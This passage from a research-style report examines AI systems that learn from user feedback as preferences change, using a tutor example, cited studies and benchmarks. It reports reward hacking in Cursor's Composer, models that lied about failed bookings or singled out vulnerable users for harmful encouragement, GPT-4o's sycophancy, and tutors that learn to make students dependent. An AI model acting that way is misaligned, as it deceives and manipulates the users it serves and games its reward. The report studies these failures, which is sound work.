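|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Answers to its questions | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory at all. Once its notes left no apparent ambiguity, it stopped asking. Corrections fixed this problem because they arrive whether or not the agent is uncertain. Asking before acting mainly prevented early mistakes.

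Scores before and after the change are hard to compare directly. The agent without memory improved from 32.3% to 44.8% in the household tasks, which suggests that the new preferences were easier to guess. The full system's lead over this agent shrank from 38 points to 24.

Liang and colleagues also prove a bound on mistakes. If a user's preferences switch at most K times in T rounds, an agent that never receives corrections can go on making mistakes in proportion to T. One that updates after its first error following each switch makes about K mistakes. Rounds where the request is ambiguous add at most a number proportional to

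u · T · m⁻ᵏ

where u is the share of such rounds and the agent asks k questions, each with m equally informative answers. Two questions with four answers each would cut the chance of error in an ambiguous round to about 1/16 or less.

For a student who changed their mind ten times in a year, that means the changes would cause only about ten mistakes. But the proof assumes that one correction reveals the right action and that preferences stay fixed between switches. The simulated users also stated their corrections plainly, as in "Actually, I like Sprite most now", which removes most of the difficulty of telling preference drift from fatigue or a stricter standard. If a real student silently put up with short answers after a deadline, the system would keep its old note.

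### Updates from live products

Some companies already train on the behaviour of paying users. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published two accounts of doing this. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The user accepts a suggestion by pressing a key.

In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

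0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it is worth showing only when p is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's length and of further suggestions that it may lead to. A policy gradient then adjusts the model directly, without a separate network to predict acceptance. Rolling out a new version and collecting data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. This implies that users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

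Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks, learns in a similar way. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become much worse. In a live comparison, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. Both accounts come from the company and give no margins of error.

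Composer also found ways to avoid bad rewards. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing the rewards. An AI tutor could have a similar problem if its developer discarded every unrated exchange, because it could avoid bad ratings by giving replies that students don't bother to rate.

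The speed of these updates depends on the number of users. Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is noisy and that training needs large batches even when all the data come from the latest version. They are exploring models for particular organisations, which would learn from fewer people but still combine feedback from many. Users currently react within an hour of an edit, and the team expects feedback to become rarer as the model takes on longer jobs.

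### How far ahead these systems look

| System | Where it stores what it learns | Learned value function | What an action gets credit for | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suhr and Artzi's follower | Weights, retrained every round | No | Feedback before the next action, or borrowed from up to eight actions later | Pooled |
| Chen and colleagues' tangram player | Weights, retrained every round | No | One label, based on later messages in the game | Pooled |
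| OpenClaw-RL, personal agents | Weights, updated every 16 samples | No | The next message or tool result | One, or three sharing a model |
| PAHF | Notes | No | The correction that follows | Separate notes for each user |
| Cursor Tab | Weights, updated every 1.5 to 2 hours | No | Acceptance or rejection, with some allowance for further suggestions | Pooled |
| Cursor Composer | Weights, updated as often as every five hours | None described | The user's reaction, usually within an hour | Pooled |

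None of these systems uses TD learning to predict a user's feedback weeks ahead. They succeed because the reactions they learn from come soon after the action, and because most of them learn from many users. In the tutor example, the learner would have no reason to prefer explaining to answering, even if an unrated action received the reward from later feedback. If the student left the explanation unrated and then praised the harder work, the explanation would receive +1, the same as answering, because Suhr and Artzi's rule keeps only the sign of the feedback.

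### Do lessons have to reach the weights?

People who doubt that weight updates are necessary point to how much a model can already learn from what it reads. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* notes that a model can learn a new writing style or notation from a few examples in its context. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel says he believes AI companies are betting that a model might not need to change its weights if its context could hold six months of work, which is how long new employees often need to become useful. Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

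Patel himself disagrees, arguing that a context that keeps growing with experience can't scale, and that compressing experience into weights helps a model generalise. He adds that developers can train a model to program by running a thousand copies of the same task, but nobody can rerun an election or the founding of a business. A model has to learn such things from a few long attempts in the real world, and what it learns is lost if it stays in the context. Teaching one student for a year is a similar problem.

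Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed derive the need to keep learning from the big world hypothesis. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, they say their goal is a trillion-parameter mind that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts. Jessy Lin, a founder of Engram, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that understanding new situations is now the main bottleneck, and that this understanding belongs in the weights. All three run companies that depend on these claims being right.

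PAHF shows that notes are enough to follow a preference that a user can put into words, at least with simulated users. The one-user results from OpenClaw-RL also suggest this. For a rule like "keep it short before exams", there is little reason to change the model's weights.

The tangram and card games show that weight updates can teach a skill. In the tangram game, a model went from 31% to 82% at recognising abstract shapes from strangers' descriptions, and a page of notes seems unlikely to produce that gain. But neither study compared its method with a memory, so the results don't show that weight updates are necessary. Both also pooled data from many people. The only direct comparison, in OpenClaw-RL, favoured weight updates when users shared a model. That gives a company a reason to train on all its users, but it doesn't help much with a single student.

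Evidence on very long contexts is thinner. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that performance may degrade when a company serves a model at a longer context length than it used in training. Patel takes this as a sign that training on short contexts doesn't fully carry over to long ones. This is a problem with how companies train models, and more training at long lengths might fix it.

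The two sides may also be arguing about a boundary that is becoming less clear. A method described on NVIDIA's developer site keeps training the model on the text it is reading, which compresses the context into weights with a constant amount of computation per token. According to Transformer, Google's Titans attaches a small memory network that changes its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes MetaClaw, which combines a language model's policy with a growing library of written skills.

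A tutor could divide the work in a similar way. Notes would record what the student has said they want. A small value network, trained by TD on that student's feedback, would predict which replies lead to better feedback later. The language model would stay frozen and propose the replies. This would avoid catastrophic forgetting in the main model and interference between students. None of the systems described here uses this design, and one student's feedback might be too sparse to train even a small network.

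## When the learner changes what the user wants

A value network that learns which replies lead to more positive feedback will also learn which replies turn the student into someone who gives more positive feedback. A good explanation can have this effect by making harder work enjoyable, but so can an answer that leaves the student unable to start a problem alone.

### A third choice in N

Suppose the tutor can also take over a problem and hint that the student could never have solved it. The student rates this 0 but becomes dependent on the tutor, and from then on rates every direct answer +2. Creating dependence and then always giving direct answers therefore has a discounted return of 2γ/(1 − γ).

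| γ | Always answer | Always explain | Create dependence, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 14.2 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 149.2 | 198 |

Explaining becomes better than answering at γ = 0.5, but creating dependence becomes better than both at the same point, so explaining is not the best choice at any γ. Maximizing average reward also favors dependence, which earns 2 per step while explaining earns 1.5. Suppose an actor-critic tutor always explains, and its critic has learned to assign a value of 20 to the state where the student is dependent. If the tutor then creates dependence by accident, the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 14.2 = +3.8, which makes the actor more likely to do it again.

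The two thresholds coincide only because of the numbers in the example. If the dependent student rated answers +1.6, explaining would be best for γ between 0.5 and 0.875. At +1.5 or less, making the student dependent would not be best for any γ. But a designer can't choose γ to fit these ratings, because nobody knows in advance how a student will rate a tutor after coming to depend on it. A value function is useful because it takes later ratings into account, but for the same reason it favors influencing the user whenever doing so raises those ratings enough.

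### Rewards that actions can change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extend the Markov decision process to such cases. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has the usual states and actions, plus a set Θ of "cognitive states". A cognitive state θ includes anything about the person that affects how they judge an action, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). A single transition function,

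T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state together, so the learner's actions can change how the person will judge later ones.

The tutor's student has two cognitive states, independent and dependent. The independent student gives the original ratings, and we assume the dependent student rates answers +2 and everything else 0. Explaining is the best policy under the independent student's ratings, while answering is best under the dependent student's. Carroll and colleagues call a problem like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Choosing a policy therefore requires someone to decide which state's ratings count.

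Including θ in the state, as the Markov assumption requires, and maximising the usual sum of rewards is not enough, because that sum scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step. Carroll and colleagues point out that this is already a choice between the person's different selves, and for the tutor, this choice rewards dependence.

### Eight ways to decide whose judgement counts

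Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a failure in each.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for every step | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, for every step | Locks in early preferences |
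| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each step without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided that the system leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Still rewards influence that pays off at once, and makes the system less capable |
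| Privileged reward | A single reward function chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become, none of whom may do worse than under inaction | Often allows only inaction |

The 18 points for creating dependence are calculated using the real-time reward objective. Carroll and colleagues prove when influence becomes optimal in a simple class of problems with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, influence is optimal over a long enough horizon. For the tutor, without discounting, creating dependence is the only optimal choice when the horizon is five steps or longer.

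Neither version of the student would choose the takeover, though. The independent student rates the takeover 0 and an answer +1, while the dependent student rates them 0 and +2. Real-time reward favors the takeover only because it makes the student rate answers more generously. A defender of real-time reward could reply that +2 means the dependent student is more satisfied, but that assumes ratings are comparable before and after the change, which is disputed.

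Final reward restricts the tutor even less. If the dependent student looks back over H steps and scores every answer +2, the total is 2(H − 1) whether the tutor created the dependence in the first lesson or the last. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this objective, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when flattery has already affected them.

With initial reward, a tutor correctly chooses to explain if the student is independent at the start. If the student is already dependent, the tutor keeps giving answers, even if the student later wants to work alone. A system that follows initial reward can also change people in ways that make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. The system follows his initial wishes by making him a poet and keeping him one,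 even though he rates every step −10.

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, considers only policies that are unambiguously desirable (UD), meaning that every possible self rates them at least as highly as doing nothing. From these, the system picks one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. This rules out creating dependence, because always answering scores higher by both students' ratings. But suppose the dependent student would rate explanations and harder work −1. A tutor that always explained would then fail the UD test because of the ratings of a student who would exist only if the tutor created the dependence.

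Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off between limiting a system to help that no version of the person would object to, which may leave it doing very little, and judging for themselves which influence is acceptable, which they may get wrong. The examples are tiny and built to expose failures, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The person's reward functions are also known in these examples, which makes the problem easier than it is in practice. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

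### Training on approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when a language model learns from users' approval. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, talk to simulated users in four settings. Users discussed personal problems as if with a therapist, asked for help with a booking, asked for advice on whether to try something harmful, or asked for views on politics. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They used a method that learns from separate positive and negative examples, as thumbs-up data require.

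When harmful replies could win over every user, the model began to behave harmfully within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In the advice setting, it learned to leave out the drawbacks of a harmful choice, because users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful after this training.

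Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement while behaving properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity were no different from the original model's. Training on many users therefore doesn't protect the vulnerable ones. Williams and colleagues expect a separate adapter for each user to make the problem worse.

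These experiments, which used simulated users, show that training on approval can produce deception and targeted flattery. They provide less evidence that a model will learn to change what people want. Users in the therapy setting already wanted encouragement, and those in the booking setting were misled. The advice setting comes closest, since the model changed what users did and then benefited from their later ratings, but Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic.

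A similar problem affected real users of ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

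OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the users' reactions. It now says it will block a release over concerns like the expert testers' even when user tests look good.

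This account comes from OpenAI, which calls it an early assessment. Because the company made several changes at once, outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. The update was also live too briefly to show whether it changed what users wanted. But the episode shows that a small test of what users like can miss a problem that appears within days of a full release.

In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Training with a longer horizon might reduce flattery if users eventually tire of it. In the tutor example, though, the longer horizon is what rewards the learner for making the user dependent. Carroll and colleagues describe the same dilemma for recommender systems, where a longer horizon can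 remove the incentive to use clickbait but create one to make users addicted.

### Shortening the horizon

At γ = 0, the tutor compares only the immediate rewards, 1 for answering and 0 for creating dependence, so it has no reason to plan such a change. It also has no reason to explain, unless the student's ratings already take the future into account.

A myopic learner can still learn to influence users when doing so brings immediate reward. Clickbait is optimal for a recommender that plans only one step ahead, even though it leaves users disillusioned. The harmful behaviour that Williams and colleagues report also came from conversations of only one or two turns. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and didn't significantly increase the harm, but they expect better long-horizon methods to make manipulation more effective.

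A myopic learner can also start influencing people by chance. Suppose a tutor can word its answers in a plain or a possessive style, and the student rates an answer +2 if the previous one was possessive and +1 if it was plain. The style of an answer doesn't affect its own rating, so a tutor with γ = 0 has no reason to favor either style. But if it happens to use each style in runs of ten, the first answer in a possessive run gets +1 and the other nine get +2, for an average of 1.9. The average in a plain run is 1.1. Unless the tutor takes the previous style into account, it will estimate a higher reward for possessive answers and use them more often, even though it doesn't consider future ratings. If it chose the style at random for every answer, both would average 1.5.

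*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether learners meant to be myopic stay myopic. In one test, the learner repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Defecting brought more reward in the current round, but cooperating increased the reward available in the next. With γ = 0, only the current round's reward counts, so the learner should always defect, but Q-learning sometimes learned to cooperate. Cooperation also appeared when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best.

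Population-based training selects learners by their results, which include the benefits of earlier influence. A company might compare two myopic tutors over 100 steps. One only answers, and its ratings average 1 per step. The other has a quirk that creates dependence at the first step, and its ratings average 1.98 per step. Keeping the higher-rated tutor selects for dependence, even though neither tutor planned it. In Krueger and colleagues' simulation of news recommendation, population-based training likewise made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

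Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. It also doesn't suit a tutor that is supposed to stay with one student for a year.

Myopia can also fail when the system predicts long-term outcomes. Suppose the tutor chooses each reply by its predicted effect on the student's total rating for the month, and the developer retrains the predictor every month on the latest data. Although the tutor appears to consider one reply at a time, predicting a long-term total for each reply amounts to learning action values, and choosing the reply with the highest prediction improves the policy. Carroll and colleagues show that repeating these two steps leads to the best long-horizon policy if the predictions are accurate enough. They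 add that accurate predictions are hard to obtain and that real environments keep changing.

### Penalising change

Another approach is to predict how the student's preferences would have developed without the tutor and penalise any departure from that prediction. Suppose the student would have stayed independent, and the tutor loses c points for every step the student is dependent. At γ = 0.9, creating dependence is then worth 18 − 9c, so explaining is the best choice again when c is above about 0.42.

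That works only if explaining doesn't change the student's preferences. If good explanations make the student more curious, and the penalty treats this as being as large a change as dependence, explaining is worth 14.2 − 9c. Creating dependence is then worth more than explaining at any penalty. The tutor creates dependence when c is below about 0.89 and only gives answers when c is above that. A penalty that doesn't distinguish good changes from harmful ones therefore leaves the designer to choose between harmful influence and no teaching.

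The prediction is hard to make because the tutor never observes its student living without a tutor, and students who don't have one may differ in other ways. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it can also be hard to define inaction for a real system. For a tutor, it could mean staying silent, giving only short answers, or leaving the student with a textbook.

### Asking in advance or afterwards

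The student could instead tell the tutor in September to refuse bare answers until June, whatever the student says later. The tutor then gains nothing by weakening the student's resolve. But the student may have a good reason to change the rule, such as an unexpected deadline. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that and order some. The assistant must either override what she wants now or make her first request useless.

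Asking the student afterwards takes into account what they have learned since, but the tutor may have influenced their answer. A student who has become dependent on the tutor by June may sincerely approve of everything that led to that dependence. Asking more often doesn't necessarily help, because someone whose preferences have already changed may endorse the new ones each time. A weekly review of the tutor's decisions has the same weakness if the tutor can change the student's standards within a week.

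A tutor could act only on preferences that the student endorsed in September and still endorses now, and ask a teacher or parent when the two answers differ. This applies the idea behind ParetoUD to two selves who can answer, rather than to every possible self. It works best for influence that the student can foresee, such as the tutor holding back answers to give them more practice. It works less well for influence such as a possessive tone, which few students would think to forbid.

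### Limiting what may train the model

The developer could also keep some of the student's ratings out of training. For example, ratings could determine the tone and length of replies, while work the student does without help determines whether the tutor explains. In the toy problem, a tutor rewarded only for the harder work done in H gains nothing from the student's dependence and always explains. It would also keep explaining after the deadline, when the student needs answers, because the ratings that would have made it stop are no longer used for that decision.

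Williams and colleagues also tried less drastic limits. Adding safety examples improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even at up to 75% of the training data. They also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of this filter they tried was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations the filter let through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead.

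Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal the problem either. When Williams and colleagues let one of the trained models reason privately before replying, its reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user.

### Influence that the student wants

A tutor that had no influence on its student would be useless. Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the main purpose of educational assistants and therapy chatbots. Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences from giving it an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer removing the incentive, because that leaves room for people to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

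We can't distinguish good influence from bad by the mathematics alone. Carroll and colleagues give two examples with the same structure. In one, an AI shows a man conspiracy theories that he objects to until he starts to believe them. In the other, an AI personal trainer nudges a tired user, who doesn't want the nudges until they have made the user more energetic. Most people would probably object to the first and accept the second.

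The tutor's third action can be reinterpreted in the same way. Suppose it teaches the student to ask precise questions instead of creating dependence. The student finds the exercise dull and rates it 0, but gets more out of every later answer and rates each one +2. The rewards, the TD errors and the value of 18 are the same as before. A test taken without the tutor could distinguish the two cases, because the dependent student would struggle to start the problems alone.

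## How to evaluate a learner whose target moves

Developers usually evaluate a model by training it, freezing it and scoring it on a fixed test set. A tutor that keeps learning has no final version to score, and the correct responses change as the student does. On a test written before the deadline, a tutor that correctly switches to answering afterwards scores lower than one that never switches. If the test was written after the deadline, the tutor that switches scores the same as one that has answered since the first day, even though answering early lost the second tutor 500 points.

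### Scoring the whole run

One alternative is lifetime average reward, the total reward so far divided by the number of steps. It includes early mistakes, though they count for less as the interaction goes on. A loss of 100 points lowers the average by 0.05 after 2,000 steps but by only 0.001 after 100,000.

In test-then-train evaluation, the evaluator scores the system's response to each new exchange before the system learns from it. Chen and colleagues did this with whole rounds of their tangram game. They measured each version's success rate over about 330 games, then used those games to train the next version. All the data can be used for both testing and training, which is useful when one student is the only source. But the score also counts exploratory responses, so a tutor that occasionally tries an explanation during a busy period scores lower than its learned policy would without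 exploration.

Regret compares the learner's total with what other policies would have earned. Let Jₖ(π) be the reward that policy π would collect in period k, and let πₖ be the learner's own policy in that period. Following Fei and colleagues, who define both kinds of regret over separate sessions,

static regret = max_π Σₖ Jₖ(π) − Σₖ Jₖ(πₖ)

dynamic regret = Σₖ max_π Jₖ(π) − Σₖ Jₖ(πₖ)

Static regret compares the learner with the best single policy for the whole run, while dynamic regret compares it with the best policy for each period. The table shows both for the tutor over the 1,000 steps before the deadline and the 1,000 after it. The "jumpy" tutor switches only 20 steps late, but it has three false alarms before the deadline and gives answers for 100 steps after each one.

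| Tutor | Total reward | Average per step | Static regret | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 2,000 | 1.00 | 0 | 500 |
| Always explains | 2,000 | 1.00 | 0 | 500 |
| Switches 200 steps late | 2,400 | 1.20 | −400 | 100 |
| Jumpy | 2,340 | 1.17 | −340 | 160 |
| Switches at the deadline | 2,500 | 1.25 | −500 | 0 |

The tutor that switches 200 steps late earns 400 points more than either fixed policy, but 100 fewer than it could have. Fei and colleagues argue that a single fixed policy is a poor benchmark when rewards change, because it may do badly. Dynamic regret is stricter, but evaluators can calculate it only in a simulation or a toy problem, because nobody knows what the best possible tutor would have earned from a real student.

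Recovery time is the number of steps between a change and the point where the learner again does about as well as it could. For the late tutor this is 200 steps, but an evaluator who waited for a 100-step moving average to reach 95% of the best available reward would measure 290. The jumpy tutor recovers ten times as fast as the late one but earns less overall, so recovery time is misleading without a count of false alarms.

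Retention, or how well the system still follows preferences that haven't changed, needs a separate score. Suppose 10% of the test questions concern a changed preference, and the tutor goes from 0% to 100% on those while falling from 90% to 79% on the rest. Its overall score stays at about 81%, which shows neither the successful update nor the damage.

In their tests of the note-taking system PAHF, Liang and colleagues also tracked the average error rate over all learning passes so far. For example, error rates of 60%, 30% and 15% average 35%, while a final score would show only the 15%. They also recorded how often the system needed feedback, because a system could avoid errors by asking about everything. However, each learning phase repeated the same scenarios several times, and a real student seldom asks the same question twice.

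These totals are useful only if the ratings measure what matters. A tutor that made its student dependent at the first step, and then received +2 for every answer, would collect 3,998 points, far more than the "perfect" 2,500. Dynamic regret may not reveal the problem either. Fei and colleagues allow rewards to depend on what the learner did earlier, but they compare policies using the rewards as they turned out. Once the student is dependent, giving answers produces no further regret. The evaluator therefore needs evidence besides the ratings, such as how many problems the student can solve alone.

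### Which ratings to add up

If the student's preferences have changed, the evaluator must choose which ones to score by, even when the ratings are honest. The evaluator can score each step by the student's preferences at the time, or score the whole run by either the earlier or the later preferences.

| Tutor | Earlier preferences throughout | Preferences at the time | Later preferences throughout |
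|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Always explains | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Switches 200 steps late | 2,600 | 2,400 | 1,400 |

A different tutor wins in each column. If a deadline caused the change, the middle column seems right, because the student was free before the change and busy after it. The choice is harder if the student has grown impatient, particularly if the tutor caused the impatience. Looking back in June, the student might endorse any of the three columns, or decide that none of them measures what mattered. An evaluator can at least report all three, and the choice matters less if the same tutor wins in each.

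### Did the system improve, or did the user?

People learn how to work with a system, so its scores can rise even if it learns nothing. In the card game that Suhr and Artzi used, the share of instructions about a single card rose from 81.5% to 88.7% as the rounds went on. Players gave fewer instructions about several cards and referred less often to landmarks such as trees and ponds. Some of these changes probably made the instructions easier to follow.

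To measure this effect, Suhr and Artzi deployed the first and last versions side by side at the end of the experiment. They assigned players to versions at random and did not tell them which one they had. The first version carried out 70.4% of instructions correctly, up from 66.7% at the start of the experiment, and the last version carried out 83.6%. The 3.7-point rise must come from the players or their instructions, because the first version hadn't changed. The other 13.2 points of the overall gain are the difference between the two versions with the same pool of players.

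Chen and colleagues used the same control. Their players' instructions became shorter and less varied in the first three rounds, but this barely helped the original model. The effect of user adaptation can therefore be large in one task and negligible in another, so each study has to measure it.

By the final round, players may have adapted specifically to the latest version, which would put the old one at a disadvantage. Testing both versions on newcomers as well would show how much of the difference depends on players' experience.

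For a single student, a developer could alternate between the current tutor and a frozen copy of the old one. But what the student learns from one tutor on Monday affects the session with the other on Tuesday. The student would also probably notice that only one of them takes the deadline into account.

### Comparisons without a replay

A developer can compare tutors by randomly assigning many students to each, since one student's year can't be replayed with a different tutor. If students' average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the developer needs about 98 students per group for an 80% chance of distinguishing an average of 1.2 from one of 1.0 at the 5% significance level. Each student would have to use the tutor long enough to go through a change. The result shows which tutor works better on average, but an individual student may still do better with the other.

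Simulated users are much cheaper than real ones, and a developer can reset them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language models acting as customers with 451 people playing the same roles. Both groups dealt with the same AI agent on 165 airline and retail tasks. A similarity index from 0 to 100 averaged six scores, covering how users wrote, how much information they gave, how they asked for clarification, how they reacted to errors, how often the agent succeeded with them and how they rated it.

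For a behaviour such as politeness, the index doubles the lower of the simulator's and people's rates, divides by the sum of the two rates and multiplies by 100. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3% of theirs, so its politeness score was 2 × 15.3/64.3 × 100, or about 48. The best simulator scored 76.0 on the whole index, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. The index compares averages, so a simulator could score well without behaving like any individual person.

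The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on as many as 77.8% with simulators. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to simulators that volunteer too much information and rarely lose patience. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did on how human it seemed and on willingness to use it again, but slightly lower on completing the task. Telling a simulator about these differences didn't fix them. In a small test, a prompt based on the findings lowered one model's index from 70.9 to 64.6.

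An automatic check of the outcome was not a good substitute for people's judgement. Of the conversations that failed the check, participants considered 70.6% successful. Of those that passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some participants may have missed errors in the database, but the check also did not distinguish correct refusals from completed requests.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable, concluding that simulators can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in evaluating assistants over several turns. The two findings are compatible if simulators inflate every system's score by about the same amount, which would preserve the ranking. Such uniform inflation is less likely when preferences change. For example, a simulated student who politely announces a deadline shortens the recovery time of a tutor that relies on announcements, but does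 little for one that relies on subtler signs. Zhou and colleagues recommend running broad comparisons with simulators, then checking the ranking with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

### Benchmarks with changing preferences

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can work out that a preference has changed when the user never says so. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct advice. The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversations. A program first sets how the user's preferences change, and language models then write conversations to match, so the designers know the intended answer. The tested model reads the history and picks one of five replies. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference.

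The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores can fall below chance because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models, including some of the 25, had answered incorrectly without the history. When models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if their errors were spread evenly. Accuracy was 2.7 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. These differences are consistent but small, so most of the difficulty on the full benchmark comes from something other than using outdated preferences.

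A smaller test isolates the problem better. On 200 questions, Li and colleagues gave two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, only the conversations relevant to the changed preference. The models scored 27.0% and 58.0%, no better than the 28.5% and 63.5% they had scored with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. The models had the relevant conversations but did not draw the right conclusion from them. Asking the user a single question might have supplied the missing information.

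When a standard keyword search was used on the history, Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2%. The search found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5% of questions, less often than a random selection of the same size would have. A message about a new job doesn't mention Socratic discussion, so a search for that old preference is unlikely to find it.

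The intended answers may also be less certain than the scoring implies. Three people were shown the old preference and the conversation about the life event, and a majority chose the intended new preference on 86.7% of 60 questions. But they were choosing among options, and a real chief executive might still enjoy Socratic discussion. To set realistic rates of change, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six preferences before and after events they had planned. After 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings, two to five ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale, though some of that movement may be noise.

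By that measure, most events leave people's preferences largely unchanged, but 59% of the benchmark's questions concern a changed preference. An assistant told only about a user's new job would usually be right to assume the old preference still holds. That doesn't fully justify the models' errors, because later conversations in many of the histories express the new preference.

Other benchmarks test different parts of the problem. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 synthetic users with 1,300 preferences to test whether models follow preferences over long histories, which is closer to testing retention. Models performed worse as histories grew longer and users expressed themselves less directly. According to Li and colleagues, Memora requires a model to update a memory repeatedly, and STALE tests whether a model notices that an earlier fact about the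 user no longer holds. Neither includes the old preference as an answer option.

*HorizonBench* tests how well a model reads a finished history, so the model's replies can't affect what the user wants later. The tests of PAHF let the system learn from corrections, but the designers decided in advance how the simulated users would change. A system could do well on both benchmarks and still make a real student dependent on it.

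### Testing a reward model on later preferences

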